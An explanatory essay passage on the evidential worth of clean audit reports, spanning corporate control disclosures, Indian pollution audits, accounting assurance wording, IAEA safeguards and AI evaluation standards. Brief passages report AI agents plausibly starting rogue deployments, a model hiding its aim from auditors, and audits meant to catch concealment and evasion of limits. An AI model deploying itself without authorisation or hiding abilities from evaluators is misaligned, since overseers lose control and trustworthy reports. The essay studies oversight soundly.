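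If reviewers in general catch and report 32.4% of material weaknesses, and wrongly report one at 5% of sound companies, a clean report should lower a reader's estimate of the chance of a weakness from 20% to about 15%. The true detection rate could be higher, because a company that finds a weakness early may repair it before it causes an error, and so would never enter the sample. It could also be lower, because the sample leaves out companies whose errors nobody has discovered. Rice and Weber warned that their results might not apply to weaknesses that do not lead to restatements.

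Their evidence on which companies stayed silent suggests that incentives mattered. Companies were less likely to report a weakness if they needed outside capital, were large, or paid their auditor more for services other than the audit. Companies in poor financial health, and those that had recently changed their managers or auditor, were more likely to report one. New managers can blame a weakness on their predecessors, which may make it easier to admit.

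Companies also reported more weaknesses when their auditors put in more effort, so some weaknesses probably went unreported because the companies didn't know about them. In a dissertation on how auditors respond to weak controls, Calvin (2017) cited earlier research suggesting that they miss most material weaknesses.

The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US stock markets, published figures in *Enhancement of Emerging Growth Company Accommodations and Simplification of Filer Status* (2026) on the share of companies whose managers reported ineffective controls. In fiscal years 2021 to 2024, the average was about 5% for the largest class of company, 16% for the middle class and 42% for the smallest. Most companies in the smallest class have no auditor's opinion on their controls.

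Large companies can afford better controls, so much of this difference is probably real. But admitting a weakness may also hurt a small company less, because investors are unlikely to single it out for something so many others report. PwC found that an average of 46% of companies going public between 2020 and 2025 disclosed at least one material weakness.

Where the SEC had assessments from both managers and auditors, it found only two disagreements. This is weaker confirmation than it looks, because managers and auditors tell each other about the weaknesses they find. If each independently missed half of all weaknesses, together they would miss a quarter, but if one adopted the other's conclusion, they would still miss half.

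The evidence on whether the auditor's opinion improves reporting is mixed. SEC staff concluded in a 2011 study that auditors' testing had generally led companies to disclose deficiencies that managers had not disclosed before. But Jennifer McCallen and colleagues examined the exemption for low-revenue companies in a 2024 working paper, which the SEC also cites, and found no significant change in the weaknesses that managers reported or in the quality of the accounts.

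In May 2026 the SEC proposed to require the auditor's opinion only from companies that have filed reports for at least five years and have at least $2 billion of shares held by the public. This would exempt about 1,600 more companies. In a letter opposing the plan, the law professor Georgiev (2026) calculated that about 81% of the domestic companies the SEC analysed would be exempt by default. The McCallen study offers limited support for a change this large, because it covered companies with revenue under $100 million. A large company has more to lose by admitting a weakness, and Rice and Weber found that large companies were less likely to admit one.

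### What happened to companies that gave a warning

Rice and Weber later worked with Biyu Wu to find out whether companies faced consequences for not reporting weak controls. The American Accounting Association's *Now further reason for doubt about SOX 404*, a press release about their 2015 paper, reports that they examined 659 companies that restated their accounts between November 2004 and 2010. Of these, 134 had reported a material weakness before restating and 525 had not. Of those 525, 314 acknowledged weak controls when they restated. Of the 448 companies that acknowledged a weakness at some point, 134 (30%) did so before restating, which is close to the earlier figure.

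The researchers compared what happened to the two groups after the restatement. They allowed for the size of the error, how long it had lasted and how the stock market reacted.

| Outcome after the restatement | How much more likely for companies that had given a warning |
|---|---|
| Class-action lawsuit | 5 to 10% |
| New chief executive or finance chief within a year | 15 to 26% |
| Change of auditor | 6 to 9% |
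| Enforcement action by the SEC | About 6% |

The companies that gave a warning did no better on any of these outcomes, and usually did worse, even among companies with signs of deliberate misstatement. The researchers attributed this to the difficulty managers have, after giving a warning, in claiming that they did not know about the weakness. Weber said he was only mildly surprised that companies were not punished for staying silent, but much more surprised that candid companies were penalised.

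Reporting a weakness could still lower an executive's overall chance of a lawsuit. Suppose that if he keeps quiet, there is a 10% chance that the company will have to restate its accounts, and a 40% chance of a lawsuit if it does. If he reports the weakness and repairs it, the chance of a restatement falls to 5%, but the chance of a lawsuit after one rises to 48%. His overall chance of a lawsuit therefore falls from 4% to 2.4%. The researchers studied only companies that had restated, so they would see the rise from 40% to 48% but miss the restatements that the repair had prevented.

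Reporting a weakness may hurt the executive straight away, though, while the lawsuit is years off and may never come. In a 2009 study cited by the SEC, Hollis Ashbaugh-Skaife and colleagues found that when companies with reported deficiencies later received a clean opinion from their auditor, their cost of equity fell by an average of about 1.5 percentage points. Investors had apparently been demanding a higher return because of the weakness. An executive who never looks for weaknesses avoids that added cost and can truthfully say later that he did not know of any.

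### When readers cannot see the effort

The economist Paul Milgrom proved in 1981 that if buyers know a seller has information, they should treat silence as the worst possible news. Suppose ten people are selling cars, and each has a mechanic's report that scores the car from 1 to 10, with no two scores the same. They can withhold the report but cannot forge it. If buyers assume that a car with no report is average, at 5.5, everyone with a 6 or better will show theirs. The remaining cars average 3, so the owners of the 4 and the 5 will show theirs too. This continues until only the owner of the worst car has nothing to gain by showing the report.

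In 1985 Ronald Dye showed that the argument fails when buyers are unsure whether the seller has any information. Suppose 200 of 1,000 companies have a material weakness, and half of each group have examined their controls carefully. The 400 sound companies that did so prove that their controls work. The other 600 stay silent, and 200 of them are flawed, so a silent company has a 33% chance of being flawed. If everyone knew that all 1,000 had looked, only the 200 flawed companies would be silent, and investors could identify every one.

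In Dye's case, the 100 companies that know about their weakness can hide among 500 that never looked. This fits the explanation Rice, Weber and Wu gave for their results. Managers who say nothing can plausibly claim ignorance because many other managers really are ignorant.

Emeric Henry applied similar reasoning in 2009 to researchers who choose how many experiments to run and which results to publish. If the public knows that a company ran ten experiments and sees seven results, it can assume that the other three were unfavourable. If the company chooses the number in private, the public can't tell whether any results are missing.

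A search that reports finding nothing has the same weakness when readers cannot see how hard anyone looked. Suppose a thorough search misses 10% of problems and a cursory one misses 90%. If nine searches in ten are cursory, a problem goes unreported 82% of the time:

0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82

The table applies this to the 1,000 companies, with no false alarms.

| Search | Companies | Flawed and reported | Flawed and missed | Sound | Chance that a cleared company is flawed |
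|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thorough | 100 | 18 | 2 | 80 | 2.4% |
| Cursory | 900 | 18 | 162 | 720 | 18.4% |
| All | 1,000 | 36 | 164 | 800 | 17.0% |

A company that pays for a thorough search and passes deserves to have readers lower their estimate to 2.4%. If readers can't tell which search the company bought, they will lower it only to 17%, the same as for a company that barely looked. The thorough search also costs more and is nine times as likely to find something the company must report. Over time, more companies will probably choose the cursory search, and a clean report will become even weaker evidence.

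Companies can try to escape this by showing their effort. An exempt company may still pay an auditor to test its controls, and Milgrom's argument suggests that sound companies would do so to stand out. The SEC estimates that fewer than 6% of exempt companies did in 2024. But Milgrom's argument assumes that disclosure is cheap, and the SEC cites estimates that the exemption saves a company between $100,000 and $759,000 a year. A lender therefore should not conclude that exempt companies that skip the test are hiding something.

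### Changing who pays the auditor

In the Indian state of Gujarat, industrial plants with high potential to pollute must submit an environmental audit every year. The plant chooses the auditor and pays the fee. The auditor visits three times a year to measure pollution in the plant's air and water, and sends a report to the state regulator. An auditor who files a false report can lose their licence, and the regulator punishes polluters. In the year before the experiment, it disconnected the utilities of about 10% of the plants.

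Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, worked with the regulator to test a different arrangement on 473 plants over two years. About half kept the old system. For the other half, the researchers made four changes together:

- They assigned each plant an auditor at random.
- They paid the auditors from a central fund, at a fixed rate of 45,000 rupees in the first year.
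- They sent engineers from independent colleges to repeat a random 20% of the readings, without warning.
- In the second year, they paid more accurate auditors more, from 35,000 rupees per audit for the worst quarter to 52,500 for the best half.

Under the old system, plants reported paying about 24,000 rupees on average for an audit, while a proper one at a typical textile plant cost around 40,000. For the lower amount, auditors often could not have taken all the readings they reported. The fee alone would have given a reader good reason to suspect a cursory search.

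Auditors in the old system reported that 93% of plants were within the legal limit for soot and other fine particles. When the engineers took their own measurements, 59% of plants were over it. The auditors had reported 73% of plants in a narrow band just below the limit, but the engineers found only 19% there. The engineers also found more very clean plants than the auditors had reported. An auditor who invents a figure just under the limit saves the cost of measuring, whether the plant is dirty or clean.

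The table combines the results for all pollutants. The last two rows assume that auditors never reported a reading as over the limit when it was under.

| | Old system | New system |
|---|---|---|
| Readings really over the limit | 44.3% | 38.5% |
| Readings falsely reported as within the limit | 28.8% | 5.4% |
| Share of violations that auditors reported | 35% | 86% |
| Chance that a reading reported as within the limit was really over it | 34% | 8% |

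The new system cut false reports of compliance by about 80%. It also made a clean audit much better evidence of compliance, because auditors reported 86% of violations, up from 35%. The earlier 35% is close to the share of US companies that warned about weak controls, although the two settings have little else in common.

Some audit firms worked under both systems at once, and these firms reported higher pollution at the plants where they worked under the new one, so better auditors did not explain the change. Plants in the new system also responded by polluting less. Six months after the last audits, their average pollution had fallen by 0.21 standard deviations, mostly among the dirtiest plants.

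Duflo and colleagues could not tell how much each of the four changes contributed, and thought each one's effect probably depended on the others. A plant can bribe a well-paid auditor if nobody rechecks the readings. If plants still choose their auditors, rechecks may do little, because auditors gain from a reputation for leniency. The researchers also cautioned that the results might not apply to other industries or countries. Even under the new system, 39% of the particle readings that auditors reported were just below the limit, compared with 14% of the engineers' readings.

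### Who tests AI models

AI developers run most safety tests on their own models and decide when to sell those models. A developer that finds a dangerous ability may have to delay a release, pay for stronger safeguards or turn away customers. Even honest staff may be quicker to question an alarming result than a reassuring one.

Few developers promise much independent checking inside the company. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* assessed the published safety policies of 12 developers, and seven scored 0% for involving internal auditors. The median score for having an executive in charge of risk was also 0%. These scores cover only written policies, and a company may do more in practice.

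Outside evaluators have different incentives, but they need the developer's cooperation. METR lists 15 evaluation reports on AI models published between March 2023 and September 2026, and it worked with the developers on 12 of them. The other three, done without any company involvement, were all on Chinese models from DeepSeek and Qwen whose weights anyone could download. When a model's weights aren't public, an evaluator who loses the developer's goodwill may lose access to internal versions and records.

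METR is funded by donations and does not accept payment for this work, so it avoids the most obvious conflict in the Gujarat system, where the plant paid the auditor. But METR still has something to lose, because developers give it free model access and tokens, which it also uses for its other research.

METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) is unusually open about what the developers it examined could control. METR wrote a private report for each of the four developers, and each then approved what private information could be made public. The developers saw a draft of the public report a week before publication but had no right to approve it as a whole. METR called this a meaningful improvement on earlier agreements, which required it to submit some reports for approval.

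Any company could also leave without public notice until it had approved its private information for publication. Suppose 100 companies join an exercise like this and 20 have a serious problem. The evaluator finds 18 of the 20 problems, and 9 of those 18 companies then leave. The public report covers the remaining 91 companies and identifies 9 with a problem. The exits don't affect the results for the 82 companies it clears, since 2 of them have a problem whether or not anyone leaves. But readers who use the published cases to estimate how common the problem is will get about 10%, when the true figure is 20%.

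Redactions can weaken a finding of no problem at a named company, because the missing passage may contain evidence of one. METR said it would note a redaction if it considered the missing information highly relevant to its conclusions about risk. It also said that, apart from any exceptions noted in the report, nothing important to those conclusions was missing. Readers have to trust METR's judgement of what was important. METR acknowledged that companies had removed some interesting supporting details without a note in the report.

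METR also left out some unflattering claims that it could not solidly defend and that had little bearing on its main assessment. Each omission may be reasonable, but if an evaluator drops weak evidence only when it is unflattering, the published evidence will look better than the full evidence. Three weak signs of the same problem may together be worth reporting, as with the three teams that each stayed below their company's threshold.

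Despite the companies' influence, METR reported that agents inside these companies could plausibly have started small rogue deployments, and said it stood by its findings. It also wrote that the exercise was not designed to provide robust accountability, and that later assessments should have clearer standards for what companies must disclose. METR lists a second exercise, covering August to October 2026.

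### Damaging findings that developers published

Developers have also published findings that hurt them. OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face break-in, and Anthropic disclosed its own four break-ins and the gap in its biological-weapons filters. These disclosures show that the two companies don't always withhold bad news.

How much a disclosure shows about a company's honesty depends on whether the news would have come out anyway. Suppose candid developers publish 80% of their damaging findings and secretive ones publish 10%. A reader who thinks a developer is equally likely to be candid or secretive should become 89% confident that it is candid after it publishes a damaging finding. But if outsiders would probably have discovered the problem, even a secretive developer has reason to announce it first. If secretive developers publish 60% of such findings and candid ones still publish 80%, the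 reader should be only 57% confident.

A break-in leaves a victim who may discover it and go public. The two victims that Anthropic had reached by 30 July had noticed nothing, so it might have been able to keep those incidents quiet. But OpenAI's disclosure had already led people to ask whether other developers had the same problem. Anthropic's disclosure of the filter failure is better evidence of candour, because outsiders had little chance of learning that the filters were off. The failure also led Anthropic to weaken its earlier claim about safety. However, Anthropic had restored the filters before it disclosed the failure, which made the admission less damaging.

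These disclosures make it more believable that the companies will publish serious problems they find. They are weaker evidence that the companies look hard enough, since Anthropic started searching for break-ins only after OpenAI's announcement.

Anthropic's candour also drew criticism, including from Rep. Casar's office. The criticism was fair, but a developer that had never searched would have had no incidents to explain. If regulators and customers punish only the developers that report problems, the others will have a reason to stay ignorant, the same one Rice, Weber and Wu found among US companies.

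Parts of the Gujarat system could help. Developers could pay into a common fund, which a regulator could use to assign evaluators and have a random fifth of the developers' own tests repeated. If a developer did ten tests carelessly, there would be an 89% chance that at least one would be repeated. Developers would also gain more from searching carefully, because readers would have a reason to believe they had done so.

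Such a system would be harder to run for AI. Gujarat had 42 audit firms in the first year of the experiment, and its engineers could return to a plant about ten days after the auditor and measure the same chimney. An evaluator repeating a developer's test would need the same version of the model, without its safeguards if the developer had removed them for the original test, and tools at least as good as the developer's. The developer would have to keep that version and give the evaluator access to it, even when it expected a worse result.

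## Wording matched to the work done

In Gujarat, an auditor who had measured a plant's chimney emissions and one who had made up the figure could send the regulator the same report. Rules about wording won't stop someone who is willing to lie, but accountants and nuclear inspectors have such rules to prevent honest people from giving readers the impression that they did more work than they did.

### Limited and reasonable assurance

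An audit gives reasonable assurance, which the *Auditing Standards of the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board*, the rules for auditing US public companies, describe as high but not absolute. IAASB's *ISAE 3000 (Revised)* (2013) is the international standard for assurance on matters other than past accounts, such as a company's carbon emissions. It lets an accountant giving limited assurance accept a greater risk of missing something, as long as the result is still "meaningful". The bar for that is low, since the result only has to be likely to raise readers' confidence by an amount "clearly more than inconsequential".

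*Limited assurance vs reasonable assurance*, from the British professional body ICAEW, explains that accountants use the same threshold for a serious error at both levels of assurance. For limited assurance they usually run fewer tests or take smaller samples, so they are less likely to find such an error. Suppose 2% of a company's invoices are wrong, which is enough to matter. An accountant who examines 150 invoices at random has about a 95% chance of finding at least one of them, and one who examines 25 has about a 40% chance. A reader who thought there was a 20% chance of such a problem should lower that to 1.2% if the first accountant finds nothing, but only to 13% if the second finds nothing.

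The two accountants must also word their conclusions differently. The first can write that "in our opinion" the company's claim is reasonably stated. The second can write only that nothing came to their attention to indicate that the claim is seriously wrong. Under the IAASB standard, the second accountant must add that the work was less extensive than for reasonable assurance and that the assurance is substantially lower. An accountant who cannot reach even this level must qualify the conclusion, decline to give one or resign.

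Limited assurance covers a wide range of work, but the standard phrase stays much the same. A company's usual auditor can review its half-year accounts mostly by questioning managers and comparing the figures with earlier ones, because the auditor already knows from the annual audit how the company keeps its books. Someone reviewing a carbon footprint that one employee calculated on a spreadsheet lacks that background, and ICAEW warns that comparisons may then provide much less assurance. ISCA, which represents accountants in Singapore, suggests that a review may be unsuitable for a bank, because questions and comparisons may leave too much risk. ICAEW advises accountants to describe what they did in plain English, since readers learn so little from the label "limited assurance".

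Readers may not weigh the label as accountants intend. In an experiment published in 2009, Kristy Hodge, Nava Subramaniam and Jenny Stewart showed people company sustainability reports with different kinds of assurance. Readers had more confidence in a report when it had reasonable assurance from a large accounting firm. They apparently considered the accountant's name as well as the level of assurance, though a familiar name is little evidence of how many invoices anyone examined.

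### Letters to underwriters

US companies usually sell shares to the public through banks called underwriters. Investors can sue the underwriters over a serious misstatement in the offering document, but underwriters have a defence if they carried out a reasonable investigation. To help show that they did, underwriters ask the company's accountants for a "comfort letter", which often covers unaudited figures.

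The PCAOB's *AS 6101* sets out what accountants may say in comfort letters to underwriters. It includes a model letter, dated 28 June, in which the accountants claim less about the later periods because they did less work on them.

| Period | What the accountants did | What they tell the underwriter |
|---|---|---|
| Year to 31 December | Full audit | In their opinion, the accounts follow the SEC's rules on form |
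| January to March | Review of the quarter's accounts | Nothing came to their attention to suggest that the accounts need significant changes |
| April and May | Read the monthly accounts and questioned officials | Nothing came to their attention to suggest an undisclosed fall in sales, income or other listed items |
| 1 to 23 June | Read minutes and questioned officials | A similar statement, with a warning that the work was "even more limited" |
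| 24 to 28 June | Nothing | Their work did not extend to these days |

The accountants describe their procedures and leave the underwriter to decide whether those procedures are enough. They cannot write that they did whatever they considered necessary. They should also avoid words such as "check", "test" and "limited review" unless they explain what the work involved. They must say that their procedures might not reveal important problems.

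The accountants and the underwriter agree in advance on what the letter will cover, usually using a draft. The accountants may not add that nothing else of interest came to their attention, because they cannot know what else would interest the underwriter. They also may not report an absence of "adverse changes", since the phrase has no clear meaning, and must instead address any rise or fall in named items, such as sales or long-term debt. They must stay within their expertise, so they should not comment on a company's floor space just because they can measure it.

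Anthropic's July statement that Opus 5 had "no new concerning alignment properties" would have broken several of these rules if an accountant had written it. "Concerning" is as vague as "adverse", and the phrase covers every property a reader might worry about, whether or not anyone looked for it. Anthropic could have followed the accountants' practice by listing the behaviours it tested for and reporting the result for each.

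A precise statement can still leave out something the reader would want to know. If a company's sales are $3 million lower in April than a year earlier and $4 million higher in May, the accountants can report no decrease for the two months together.

Negative assurance about later changes also has a time limit. Accountants can give it only up to a date less than 135 days after the end of the last period they audited or reviewed. After an audit to 31 December, the last such date is normally 14 May, but a review of the first quarter restarts the count from 31 March. From the 135th day, the PCAOB lets accountants report only what they did and what they found. For example, they could write that they asked the finance chief about new debt and he said there was none, but not that nothing came to their attention to suggest new debt, because that would imply a judgement of their own. The exact cutoff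 is arbitrary, but having a fixed one means that accountants don't have to argue with each underwriter about when their knowledge is too old.

Comfort letters depend on expert readers. An underwriter can ask for more procedures before the accountants sign, and is not allowed to circulate the letter to investors. Anyone can read an AI developer's system card, but few readers can judge whether the tests were adequate, and most have no way to request more. A list of procedures would help these readers less than it helps an underwriter. They also need to know how often the procedures detect a problem when one exists, which the PCAOB does not ask accountants to state.

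### Nuclear conclusions that depend on access

Before 1991, IAEA inspectors in Iraq concentrated on the nuclear material Iraq had declared. They accounted for it and reported nothing seriously wrong. After the Gulf War, inspectors discovered that Iraq had been running a large secret programme to enrich uranium. Some of the work had taken place at Tuwaitha, a site the agency had been inspecting all along.

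The earlier inspections were a reasonable way to find out whether Iraq was taking material from its declared stocks, but they covered almost none of a programme that used other material in other buildings. Their clean results were about as likely whether or not such a programme existed.

In 1997 the IAEA's board approved a model for an additional protocol, an agreement that gives inspectors more information and lets them visit more places. The agency now words its conclusion about each state according to the access it has and what it has been able to evaluate. The table shows its conclusions for 2024.

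| Type of agreement | States | What the agency concluded |
|---|---|---|
| Full safeguards and an additional protocol, evaluation complete | 75 | All nuclear material remained in peaceful activities |
| Full safeguards and an additional protocol, evaluation continuing | 61 | Declared nuclear material remained in peaceful activities |
| Full safeguards, no additional protocol | 31 | Declared nuclear material remained in peaceful activities |
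| Full safeguards with an outdated protocol for small quantities | 15 | No conclusion |
| Safeguards on particular items only (India, Israel and Pakistan) | 3 | The items under safeguards remained in peaceful activities |
| Voluntary agreements with the five recognised nuclear-weapon states | 5 | Material under safeguards at selected facilities remained in peaceful activities, or left safeguards as the agreements allow |

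The agency draws the first conclusion, which it calls the "broader conclusion", only after a state has accepted an additional protocol and the agency has finished evaluating whether the state has undeclared material or activities. Morocco received the broader conclusion for the first time in 2024, while 61 other states with additional protocols were still waiting.

The 15 states without a conclusion had kept an old version of a simplified agreement, which the agency standardised in 1974 for states with little or no nuclear material. The board decided in 2005 that the original text was a weakness in the system. Many of these states probably have nothing to find, but the agency will not say so without the access needed to support the claim. AI developers could do the same and write "no conclusion" for a danger they have barely tested, even if they think it unlikely.

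For 2025, the broader conclusion again covered 75 states, and evaluations were continuing in 63. The agency's categories still don't include a detection rate. Two states can receive the broader conclusion even though a secret workshop would be much harder to find in one than in the other.

### Iran without inspectors

The agency lost most of its access to Iran's nuclear sites in June 2025, when Israel and then the United States attacked some of them. It stopped inspecting and soon withdrew its staff. In January 2026 it warned Iran that without reports and access it could not conclude that Iran had kept its declared nuclear material in peaceful use. It drew no conclusion for 2025 about the material at several Iranian facilities.

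According to the IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2026), a report to the board dated 4 June, inspectors in Iran visited only the Bushehr nuclear power plant in the latest reporting period. Iran has declared 22 nuclear facilities, three of which are units at Bushehr.

The report separates what the agency had verified, what it estimated and what it no longer knew. The agency estimated that Iran had 440.9 kg of uranium enriched up to 60% on 13 June 2025, of which it had verified 432.9 kg. It wrote that it could not provide any information about the current size, composition or whereabouts of Iran's stockpile of enriched uranium. It could truthfully have written that it had no indication that anyone had moved the uranium to a weapons programme, but with so little access that would have meant almost nothing.

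The agency was equally careful when satellite images showed regular traffic at the entrance to tunnels at Isfahan, where Iran had stored some of its most highly enriched uranium. It told Iran what it had seen and asked to inspect the tunnels, without concluding that Iran was moving the uranium.

Access to every declared facility in Iran would not be enough for the IAEA to draw a broader conclusion. Iran stopped applying its additional protocol in February 2021, and the IAEA wrote that until Iran resumes, the agency cannot give "credible assurance" that there is no undeclared material. The agency also has older, unresolved evidence of undeclared material and activities.

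A failure to verify is weaker evidence. Iran argued that the attacks and continuing threats made normal inspections unworkable, and a state under attack might keep inspectors away whether or not it had something to hide. Readers should therefore not treat "cannot verify" as an accusation, though they have less reason to feel reassured.

The same report shows how quickly a statement based on little information can go out of date. In March 2026, the agency's head told the board that he had no indication that any nuclear facilities in Iran had been hit. On 3 March, the agency saw in satellite images that the entrance buildings of the Natanz enrichment plant were damaged.

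### A reporting standard for AI tests

AI developers mostly choose their own wording, but researchers have proposed standards for what they should report. McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025), in *STREAM (ChemBio)*, set out 28 criteria for reporting benchmarks, or standardised tests, of chemical and biological ability. Among other things, a developer should report:

- which version of the model it tested, and which safeguards were on
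- how it drew out the model's abilities, and what limits it set on time or tokens
- how many times it ran the test, and how uncertain the score is
- how human experts do on the same test, or another useful comparison
- what score would show that the ability is absent or present, and whether it chose that score before testing

McCaslin and colleagues include an invented example for the last item. A developer announces in advance that a score below 60%, the average for science undergraduates, would be strong evidence that a model lacks expert laboratory skills. A score of 60% or more would be only weak evidence that it has them, because multiple-choice questions are much easier than real laboratory work, and the developer would then have to test further. Readers can see from this what a null result would mean.

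Developers can leave dangerous details out of the public report. To get credit for an omitted item, they have to share it with an independent body, such as a government AI safety institute, and include a statement from that body.

*What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (Reed, McCaslin and Righetti, 2025) applied the standard to reports on OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro. All three researchers had helped to write the standard, and the developers had published their reports before it existed. Of the 23 criteria, eight were each fully met by at least one report for at least one test, and another eight were each partly met by at least one report. No report met the other seven. None gave an example question, full details of elicitation, or a description of what result would have proved its conclusion wrong.

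An unexplained choice of test format can make a real improvement appear as a null result, as OpenAI's comparison of o3 with its older model o1 shows. OpenAI reported that both models scored 59% on an early version of the Virology Capabilities Test, using a format in which the model picks one correct answer. SecureBio, which helped create the test, later recommended a harder format in which the model must pick every correct answer. In that format, o1 scored 35% and o3 scored 44%. OpenAI could not have followed this advice before SecureBio published it, but it could have warned readers that the easier format might no longer distinguish strong models.

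A missing comparison can also hide how strong a model is. Reed and colleagues added the human scores that Google DeepMind had left out for Gemini 2.5 Pro, and found that the model beat the experts on three of six tests and plausibly matched them on the other three. The experts took a harder version of one of the six tests, so that comparison favors the model.

McCaslin and colleagues acknowledge that a developer could comply fully with STREAM and still report a highly flawed evaluation, and they warn against using the standard to judge whether a model is safe. STREAM has no criterion for reporting how often a test detects an ability in models known to have it. It has a criterion for predictions about future performance, but none for a date on which the conclusion expires.

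STREAM covers the tests a developer reports, so a reader may not learn about tests the developer left out. *Evaluation Cards* (2026) addresses this with questions about whether the developer tested earlier versions without reporting the results, and what legal or strategic reasons limited publication. It also suggests cryptographic commitments for plans that must stay private. Before testing, the developer publishes a short code computed from its plan. If it later releases the plan, anyone can recompute the code and confirm that nobody changed the threshold after seeing the score.

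### Assurance levels for AI audits

A reader also needs to know how far an auditor relied on the developer's word. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes four levels of assurance for audits of AI companies. The higher levels require more time and access, and make it harder for a company to deceive the auditor.

| Level | Time and access | What the auditor might conclude | What the auditor could still miss |
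|---|---|---|---|
| 1, limited | Typically a few weeks; use of several versions of the model and a little internal information | No evidence that the model can reliably help with novel cyberattacks | Abilities that take sophisticated elicitation; undisclosed systems; any deliberate concealment |
| 2, moderate | At least months; some access to the inside of key systems, plus company records and staff | The company's own test results hold up, and it followed its rules for this release | Problems in areas the auditor did not sample; long-running concealment |
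| 3, high | Years; full access to models and the right to examine anything | There were no undisclosed training runs above an agreed size | Extremely sophisticated deception; tampered hardware |
| 4, very high | Continuous; several independent teams, checks on hardware and surprise inspections | The company kept to agreed limits, even allowing for attempts to evade them | Evasion methods that nobody has thought of |

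Brundage and colleagues loosely estimated that a level 1 audit would cost $300,000 to $600,000 and a level 2 audit $1 million or more. The two higher levels could cost several million dollars a year, and neither was feasible in January 2026. They recommended level 1 as a minimum for all developers of the most capable models, and level 2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies. Several of the authors work for organisations that test or insure AI systems and could gain business if companies took this advice.

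Under the proposal, as in the IAEA's practice, an auditor with less access has to make a narrower claim. A level 1 auditor would be more like the team in the 2025 experiment that could only exchange messages with a model and missed its hidden aim.

The levels do not come with detection rates. "High assurance" might mean auditors would find 80% of serious problems or 99% of them. Researchers could estimate these rates by planting flaws in models and giving audit teams the access each level allows. Testing whether auditors can catch a deceptive company would be harder, because somebody would also have to hide records from them.

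The level 1 example also shows that a grade does not guarantee a clear statement. After three weeks with access to the model, the auditors write that they found "no evidence that the system can reliably assist with novel cyberattacks". The sentence gives the time spent and the type of access but does not define "reliably" or "novel". The proposal lists abilities that need sophisticated elicitation among the things level 1 misses. An accountant would have to include that kind of warning in a letter to an underwriter, but a customer who reads only the auditors' sentence will not see it.

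The label "audit" may mislead people too. Brundage and colleagues accept that level 1 work would not count as an audit under some standards in other fields. If a company advertises that it has passed an audit, many people will assume something closer to level 2 or 3.

Under the proposal, findings would lapse when an important assumption stops being true, for example because the company changes the model, rather than after a fixed period like the accountants' 135 days. This suits AI better, since a company can release a new version a week after an audit. But somebody has to notice the change. A finding that assumed Anthropic's biological filters were on would have stayed in force through the eleven months when they were off for contractors. An audit could have both a fixed expiry date and a list of events that end it sooner.

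Somebody also has to enforce the rules. An accountant who ignores the PCAOB's standards risks punishment, while AI evaluators mostly follow standards by choice. SecureBio, for example, says it follows principles that expand on AEF-1, a standard from the AI Evaluator Forum. Brundage and colleagues want a body modelled on the PCAOB that could withdraw an AI auditor's accreditation.

### Rewriting a vague statement

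Suppose a developer publishes this sentence about an invented model called Alder 3:

> We tested Alder 3 extensively and found no indication of dangerous hacking ability.

The sentence leaves out who "we" are, what they tried and what they would have called dangerous. A fuller version might read as follows, with every name, date and number illustrative.

> We are Northfield, an outside company that the developer paid to test whether Alder 3 can break into a company's network and copy a protected file without human help. Before testing, we set a threshold of success in 5% of attempts on any one practice network. Between 1 and 28 February 2027, we made 60 attempts on each of 20 networks, and none succeeded. In 31 attempts, the model entered the network but did not reach the file. The networks represented eight of the ten types on our list. We did not test hospital equipment or industrial control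 systems. We used the release version of the model with its training to refuse removed, and gave it a terminal, a debugger and 50 million tokens per attempt. Doubling the tokens on four networks produced no successes. We did not train the model further, and our finding does not cover attackers who do. To measure our detection rate, we ran the same tests on 20 models that the developer had trained to have this ability and conceal it, without knowing which models these were. We found the ability in 17 of them. A model that conceals an ability for other reasons may be harder to catch. This finding expires on 31 May 2027, or sooner if the developer changes the model or its tools, or if anyone reports that the model has succeeded on a similar network.

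The reader can now check that Northfield made enough attempts to support its threshold. If Alder 3 could succeed in 5% of attempts on one of the networks, it would have had only a 4.6% chance of failing all 60 times. The 31 partial successes are a warning that the model may not be far from the full ability.

The reader can also work out how far to change their mind, without having to guess the detection rate as a reader of the original sentence would. Northfield covered 80% of the types of network and caught 85% of the models with the ability. If the ability is equally likely to lie in any one of the ten types, the overall detection rate is about 68%. Assuming no false alarms, a reader who started with a 20% suspicion should lower it to 7.4%. With only 20 planted models, though, the 95% lower bound on the 85% figure is about 66%, and using that bound the reader should lower the suspicion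 only to about 11%.

If a developer worries that the full version would tell attackers which two types of network were not tested, it could give their names to a government institute and publish only that there were two, much as STREAM allows for dangerous details. For people who won't read five paragraphs, the summary of a system card could include a shorter version: "Northfield found no sign that Alder 3 can break into eight types of company network unaided, using tests that caught 17 of 20 models with that ability. This finding is valid until 31 May 2027 unless the model or its tools change."

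## Legal consequences of reporting that nothing was found

A company can break the law by truthfully saying that it found nothing. Suppose a man selling his house tells a buyer, "I looked for damp and didn't find any," after looking only in the kitchen. Lawyers call such a statement a half-truth. It is true, but the buyer will assume that he looked in the other rooms too, and may decide not to pay for a survey.

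The leading US cases on half-truths are about companies that sold shares and bonds. In each case, the court had to decide what readers could assume about the work behind a reassuring statement. AI developers' statements raise the same question.

### When an honest opinion misleads

Before selling securities to the public, a company files a registration statement with the SEC. In its 2005 registration statement, the pharmacy company Omnicare told investors that it believed it was obeying the law. The federal government later sued Omnicare over payments it had received from drug manufacturers. Pension funds that had bought its shares also sued under section 11 of the Securities Act of 1933, which makes a company liable for important falsehoods and misleading omissions in a registration statement, even innocent ones.

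In *Omnicare* (2015), the Supreme Court held that a sincere opinion is not a false statement of fact just because it turns out to be wrong. If a chief executive says, "I believe our TVs have the highest resolution available," and she does believe it, she has told the truth about her belief even if a rival sells a sharper television. She could be liable if she did not believe it, or if she supported it with a false fact, such as a claim that the company uses a patented technology when it does not.

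The Court wrote that "literal accuracy is not enough", because an opinion can also mislead through what the speaker leaves out. Investors who read "we believe our conduct is lawful" will expect the company to have made "some meaningful legal inquiry". They could be misled if the company never asked a lawyer, if its lawyers had advised the opposite, or if it knew that the government disagreed.

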